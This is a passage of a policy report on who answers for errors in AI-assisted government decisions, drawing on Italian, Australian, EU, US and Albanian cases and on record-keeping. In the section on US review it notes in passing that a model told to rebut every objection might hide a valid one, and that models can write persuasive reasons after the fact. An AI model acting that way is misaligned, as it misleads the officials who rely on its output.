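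A target would make this worse, because officials could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations. An agency should publish the rate together with a second opinion on a sample of cases, including some where the official agreed with the tool. Appeals are a poorer measure, since many people never appeal and nobody appeals against a licence the city wrongly granted.

SweetREX asked reviewers to write more to keep a regulation than to accept its deletion. An agency can easily avoid this by asking for a short reason either way. Consult's pre-ticked boxes are a milder version of the problem. Consult could leave the boxes beside its suggested themes empty, so that reviewers had to click to accept a theme. The Transport department's results make this worth trying, but they do not prove that it would work, and reviewers might start ticking every suggestion out of habit.

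Adding an explanation to the AI's output is a more popular measure, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Transport department's users liked seeing the AI's reasons for each theme. Given the experiments that Green cites, their approval doesn't show that they caught more errors.

An official with six hours a day for files that need 12 minutes each can handle 30 a day. If her office assigns her 90, she has four minutes for each and will have to skip something, most likely the search for facts missing from the tool's output. The research on time pressure supports limiting caseloads, but it does not establish what the limit should be.

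Planted errors could help the city decide how many files an official should handle each day. It could measure what share of the errors officials catch at 30, 60 and 90 files a day. Suppose the tool is wrong in one case in ten, and the share caught falls from 80% at 30 files to 40% at 90. An official would then let through about five errors a day at 90 files, compared with fewer than one at 30. The city could then decide whether the faster service was worth the extra errors, or whether to hire more staff.

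## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision is wrong

Even at 30 files a day, the official in this example would miss about three errors in a five-day week. Suppose that in one of them, the city's AI tool confuses a food truck owner with another trader, and she loses her licence. Governments promise that a human is responsible for such a mistake, but in practice this can mean four different things.

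| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | To whom | What may follow | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Minister, mayor or legislator | Parliament, council and voters | Questions, resignation or a lost election | Perhaps an apology or a better law |
| Legal | The public body | A court | Annulment, sometimes compensation | Her licence back |
| Disciplinary | The official | Her employer | A warning, demotion or dismissal | Nothing directly |
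| Contractual | The supplier | The city | A repair, a refund or damages | Nothing directly |

The city might correct the mistake itself, but if it refuses, the owner needs a court to do it. The other three kinds mainly help future traders, because they give people a reason to fix the tool or the way the office uses it.

The people held responsible for an error are not always those who had the power to prevent it. After Estonia's gambling tax mistake, parliament's administration dismissed a committee adviser who had no vote, while the members who had passed the bill faced no legal liability. Disciplining an official is fair only if that official had the time, information and authority to do better.

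Who answers for an error also depends on the kind of text. Courts can annul a fine that lacks a legal basis or adequate reasons. They generally review only whether a statute is constitutional, not how well legislators reasoned, so legislators answer mainly to voters for a bill that AI helped to write. Regulations fall in between, and American courts in particular examine an agency's reasons for them closely.

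### The Italian teachers

In 2016 Italy's education ministry used software to assign teachers to schools across the country. The software sent some teachers to provinces farther from home than the ones they had requested, even though the requested provinces had free posts. The teachers could not find out why. A regional court in Lazio ruled for them, partly because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an unknown algorithm. The ministry appealed, arguing that the algorithm merely expressed the ministry's own instructions in mathematical form.

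Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on such transfers more than once in 2019. Its April judgment, number 2270, held that people must be able to know the rule an algorithm applies, as Desantis (2019) explains in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*. The teachers in that case had proved particular breaches of the law, but the December judgment, *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (Consiglio di Stato, 2019), held that the procedure was defective simply because it was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts.

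The court nevertheless rejected the idea that algorithms have no place in official decisions. It encouraged their use for large, repetitive procedures and saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary ones. It set two minimum conditions:

1. *People must be able to know how the system works.* This covers who built it and how, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The agency must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it.
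2. *The decision must belong to the body that holds the legal power.* That body must be able to check whether the result is logical and lawful, and somebody in the process must be able to overrule it.

A supplier's wish for confidentiality is no defence, because a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. The ministry also had to prove that what its software did was lawful, and explain this in technical terms, rather than simply assume it.

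A commercial language model might not meet these conditions, since an agency that rents one usually knows little about its training data and cannot explain how it weighed two applications. A strict reading of the judgment could stop Italian agencies from letting such a model decide anything. The judgment is less relevant to an official who uses a model to find provisions and then writes her own reasons, which is closer to what Italy's Law 132/2025 now allows.

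Which court hears a challenge can also depend on what the agency was doing. Marongiu's *Italian Latium Regional Administrative Tribunal, Decision no. 8384, 16 may 2023* describes a challenge to software that places substitute teachers. The tribunal treated the placement as an employer's act under private law and sent the case to the ordinary courts.

### A letter that did not count as a decision

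Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) sets out what happened next:

1. A tax officer discussed the debt with Pintarich, who offered to pay the tax itself in full. The officer meant to consider the interest later.
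2. He typed some details into a template for bulk letters. A system produced the letter and sent it from another place, and he did not read it first.
3. The letter said the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest.
4. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time.
5. The office later said he still owed most of the interest. In May 2016 it formally agreed to cancel only a small part.

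All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expressed it. The officer had sent the letter, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority. The office had therefore made no decision in 2014 that prevented it from making one in 2016.

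Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, writing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers increasingly make decisions without human thought. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown a letter that an authorised officer sent in the course of his normal work. He compared it to a dictated letter that the typist returns with a mistake and the officer signs without checking. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The Institute's commentator thought that debating what counts as a decision was of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

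Under the majority's test, the office would probably have had to honour its offer if the officer had read the letter and approved it. Because he hadn't, it could take back the offer, which was worth about A$318,000. The Italian court treated a lack of human control as a failing of the agency, but the Australian office could use it as a defence. The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. That was a reasonable guess about template letters in 2018, but it is less safe now that a language model can write a different letter to each of 10,000 taxpayers without anyone at the office reading most of them.

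The reasoning might also hurt people who want to challenge a refusal. A trader whose application a program has rejected could find that, legally, nobody has yet made a decision for a court to review. This is uncertain, because the majority said its description of a decision might not fit every legal question. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asks more generally whether traditional doctrines still suit automated processes.

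Parliaments can close this gap by legislating that a computer program's decisions count as the agency's own, as Australia's Business Names Registration Act already does. Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter was a contract or a promise he had relied on, but the court refused to consider this because he raised it too late. The next taxpayer with such a letter should make that argument from the start.

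The case also shows how hard it can be to discipline someone fairly. The officer could have asked to see the letter, but the office had given him a system that sent letters before he saw them and, by his account, hundreds of templates to choose from. Whoever designed that system was at least as responsible as he was.

### A right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court that had to enforce the ruling did not know exactly what information to require, so it asked the EU's Court of Justice.

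The Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22 in February 2025. Its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help.

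If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

The GDPR also applies to public bodies, so the food truck owner could use this ruling if a program had refused her licence. The city might tell her that the tool counted two hygiene complaints against her and would have recommended approval with only one, which she could not have learned from a copy of the tool's code. She could then reply that one of the complaints was about somebody else's truck.

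A language model's account of its own reasoning may not describe what produced its answer, so the city would do better to remove one complaint from the file, run the case again and report whether the result changed. It can do this only if it has kept the file and still has access to the same version of the model.

The right applies only to automated decisions about individuals, which since the SCHUFA ruling can include some scores. It would not help a citizen who wanted to know why a model had put a clause into a bill.

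### How American courts review a regulation

Federal agencies in the United States act under the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to set aside any action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about the repeal of a car safety rule, the Supreme Court described four ways in which an agency can fail this test. Applied to a regulation on restaurant fridges, they would look like this:

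1. *Improper factors.* The agency relied on something Congress did not intend it to consider, such as the profits of one fridge maker.
2. *A missing issue.* It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, such as donated food that arrives warm.
3. *Contrary evidence.* It called 8 degrees safe although the studies in front of it said otherwise.
4. *Implausibility.* The explanation makes so little sense that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion can account for it.

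The court reviews the agency's explanation and the record (the studies, public comments and other material the agency had before it) rather than choosing the temperature itself. The agency has to defend the rule on the grounds it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot offer new ones in court. If the explanation is inadequate, the court can annul the rule or send it back to the agency. *State Farm* concerned a repeal, so the same test applies when an agency uses a tool such as SweetREX to delete rules.

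Two lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact have worked out what this could require of an agency that uses a language model. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, start from older cases about mathematical models, in which courts required agencies to explain their assumptions and methods and to defend any part that somebody challenged. They propose roughly the following minimum:

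- The agency explains how it chose the model, what instructions it gave, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable.
- Officials reason through the problem themselves. DOGE's plan allowed a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal for deregulation, which Ascher and Lewis regard as giving up that duty.
- People put independent effort into considering public comments. A federal appeals court has said that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may be unlawful, and a model's summaries can be skewed too.
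- The process leaves room for a change of mind. A model with instructions to rebut every objection might never tell officials that one of the objections was right.

The first of these is the best supported, because an agency that must explain an economic model can hardly refuse to explain a less predictable one. The last is the weakest because, by Ascher and Lewis's account, no challenger has ever met the legal standard for proving that an official had a closed mind, and the Supreme Court has declined to create a general test of open-mindedness. They also call their analysis provisional and admit that few agencies may go as far as approving whatever a model writes.

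The federal ruling against grant cancellations based on ChatGPT's classifications concerned the Constitution, so it does not settle how a court would treat an AI-drafted regulation under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Anyone bringing such a case must first find out that a model wrote the text, which agencies do not usually disclose.

### The case for judging only the final reasons

Some lawyers would object that the use of AI in drafting a regulation shouldn't matter in court, since judges don't ask which contractor or intern drafted a paragraph. A regulation is no worse because a model produced the first draft if its published reasons use real evidence and answer the serious objections, and a court can annul a regulation with bad reasons without knowing anything about AI. A duty to justify every use of a model might also lead agencies to hide their tools or avoid useful ones.

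This works well for errors that a reader can see. A restaurant association can show that the agency cited a study that does not exist, or that it never answered the food banks' letter. It works less well when the reasons may have been written after the result was chosen. A language model can argue persuasively for 5 degrees or for 8, so a well-argued text is no longer much evidence that anybody weighed the two.

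American courts sometimes look behind an agency's stated reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived. But the challengers had internal documents that contradicted that explanation. If an agency keeps no record of its instructions to a model, later challengers won't have that kind of evidence.

Courts could reasonably start with the final reasons for a rule and ask about the model only in some cases, such as when the model processed evidence or comments that no official read, or when the challenger has concrete signs that officials chose the result first and had the reasons written afterwards.

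### What a government can demand from its supplier

In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform argue that the normal way of buying software leaves American agencies without information that courts may need. Most federal purchases of AI follow Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government contracts. Part 12 covers commercial products and requires agencies to buy them where suitable ones exist. The government gets broadly the same terms as any other customer, so it has little power to demand a model's training data, its weights or the supplier's audit logs.

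Attempts to add such demands have had limited success. The White House budget office issued a memorandum on AI purchases under President Biden and replaced it under President Trump. Both memoranda bind agencies, but they reach suppliers only if an agency writes them into a contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause that would bind suppliers directly on matters such as control of data. The technology industry objected that the clause was vague and threatened intellectual property. Goodwin and Salem would instead have agencies negotiate their own terms under Part 15, though they accept that this takes longer.

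One legal argument is that a model may have absorbed racist or sexist material in training, and that if this influences a rule, the agency has unknowingly relied on an improper factor. The risk of bias is real, but the argument applies the improper-factor test too broadly. Officials have also read prejudiced material, and the court asks what the agency relied on in making the rule. A list of the billions of web pages used in training would seldom answer that question. An agency would learn more by giving the model pairs of cases that differ only in, say, the owner's surname, which requires no access to trade secrets.

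The argument about procurement is stronger for more ordinary information, such as model versions and logs. If a supplier replaces a model, the agency may be unable to reproduce earlier results. The contract should therefore fix the version, require the supplier to give notice of changes and keep old versions available for testing, and let the agency show the logs to a court. Where a supplier has real secrets, a judge could decide what the other side may see, as in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

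The same terms determine whether the supplier has to pay. Suppose an update doubles the number of traders the tool confuses with one another, and the city has to refund 300 fines. If the contract promised only access to a general-purpose model, the city will probably bear the cost. The city would have a much better claim if the contract set a maximum error rate and a method for measuring it. A supplier has a good defence if the agency wrote the faulty rule, as Michigan's unemployment agency did for MiDAS.

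### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI-generated "minister" to fight corruption (AP, 2025). The program, Diella, began as a chatbot that helped people use a government website, and Rama gave it a role in public procurement. It has no staff, building or budget of its own. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Rama replied that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026).

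The presidential decrees that appointed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister, without making it a member of the cabinet. But ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the government never named a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises them. The court described Diella as a platform for processing data that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. It added that technology cannot create, extend, transfer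 or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives that power.

This clearly states that a machine cannot hold an office, but the court did not rule that the arrangement is constitutional. It held that it could not review the decrees on the grounds the opposition had raised (ATV, *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*), so they remain in force. Two judges disagreed and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

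The four kinds of responsibility lead to the same conclusion the court reached. Suppose Diella gave a road builder's bid too low a score. Parliament could question Rama, and the builder could challenge the authority that awarded the contract. The state could discipline the staff who ran the system, and it might have a claim against a supplier. Nobody could hold Diella itself responsible in any of these ways. Switching it off would not harm it, so the threat of dismissal, which gives a human minister a reason to be careful, has no effect.

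A lawsuit has already followed this pattern. The actor Anila Bisha, who lent Diella her face and voice, says she agreed to their use only for the website's assistant. She is suing the Council of Ministers, the state's IT agency AKSHI, a state-owned company and Rama, and wants the court to suspend the "minister" until it rules, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

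AKSHI, Albania's state IT agency, built and runs Diella. Prosecutors accuse the agency's managers of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and its director was placed under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to rig tenders. Still, whoever controls the program could change how it scores bids, so its lack of friends or relatives does not protect it from corruption as fully as Prime Minister Edi Rama's supporters had hoped.

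A year after the appointment, Diella's part in procurement was still in development. The head of the procurement agency said that officials had barely finished writing the technical specifications. Rama has since announced a second system, called Gjoni, for a range of procurement procedures. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also said that, contrary to the first plans, anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. Such a check would help a losing bidder more than Diella's title of minister does.

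### What the record should contain

A bidder, a court or an employer can assign blame only if somebody recorded how the decision came about. Five items are essential:

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The model's version, settings and instructions | Whether an update or a leading instruction caused the error |
| The sources the system searched and the passages it received, with their dates | Whether the right law and facts were available to it |
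| The exact output, including any warnings | What the official saw |
| Every change that people made, and who made it | Whether the error came from the tool or from a later edit |
| The name of the person who decided, with the time and a short reason | Who had the power to stop it |

In the food truck case, the city accused the owner of selling soup without a licence in March, under a version of section 21(2) that took effect only in July. If the record shows that the system had received only the July wording, the fault lies with whoever maintains the city's collection of laws. If it had received both versions and applied the wrong one, the tool made the mistake, and the supplier may have to answer for it under the contract. If the output warned about the date and the official deleted the warning, she needs to explain why. If the log shows that she had 90 such files that day, the manager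 who assigned them also needs to explain her workload.

In each case the city remains legally responsible to the owner and should cancel the fine. The record settles who answers to the city.

A request to "explain why this rule is unnecessary" will produce a different answer from a neutral question, but reviewers can easily forget to check how the question was worded. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* recommends that officials who review an output see the prompts behind it. It also points out that the same model may answer the same question differently on another day. The agency therefore needs to keep the original output, because a correct answer on a single rerun does not show that the tool was right the first time.

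Bills need a similar record. A log of each warning, who received it and how they replied would have quickly shown whether anyone had noticed Estonia's gambling tax error before the vote.

The agency must also keep these records long enough to cover a legal challenge. Pintarich's letter was from December 2014, and his case ended almost four years later, so a log deleted after 12 months would have been no use to him. People affected by a decision should get the records about their own case without having to sue. A court may need all the records, while the public mainly needs to know that the agency used AI, for which task, and how often officials changed the result.

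For a fully automated decision, nobody can fill in the last row of the table, so the record should name the official who approved the program for that kind of case and give the date she last tested it.
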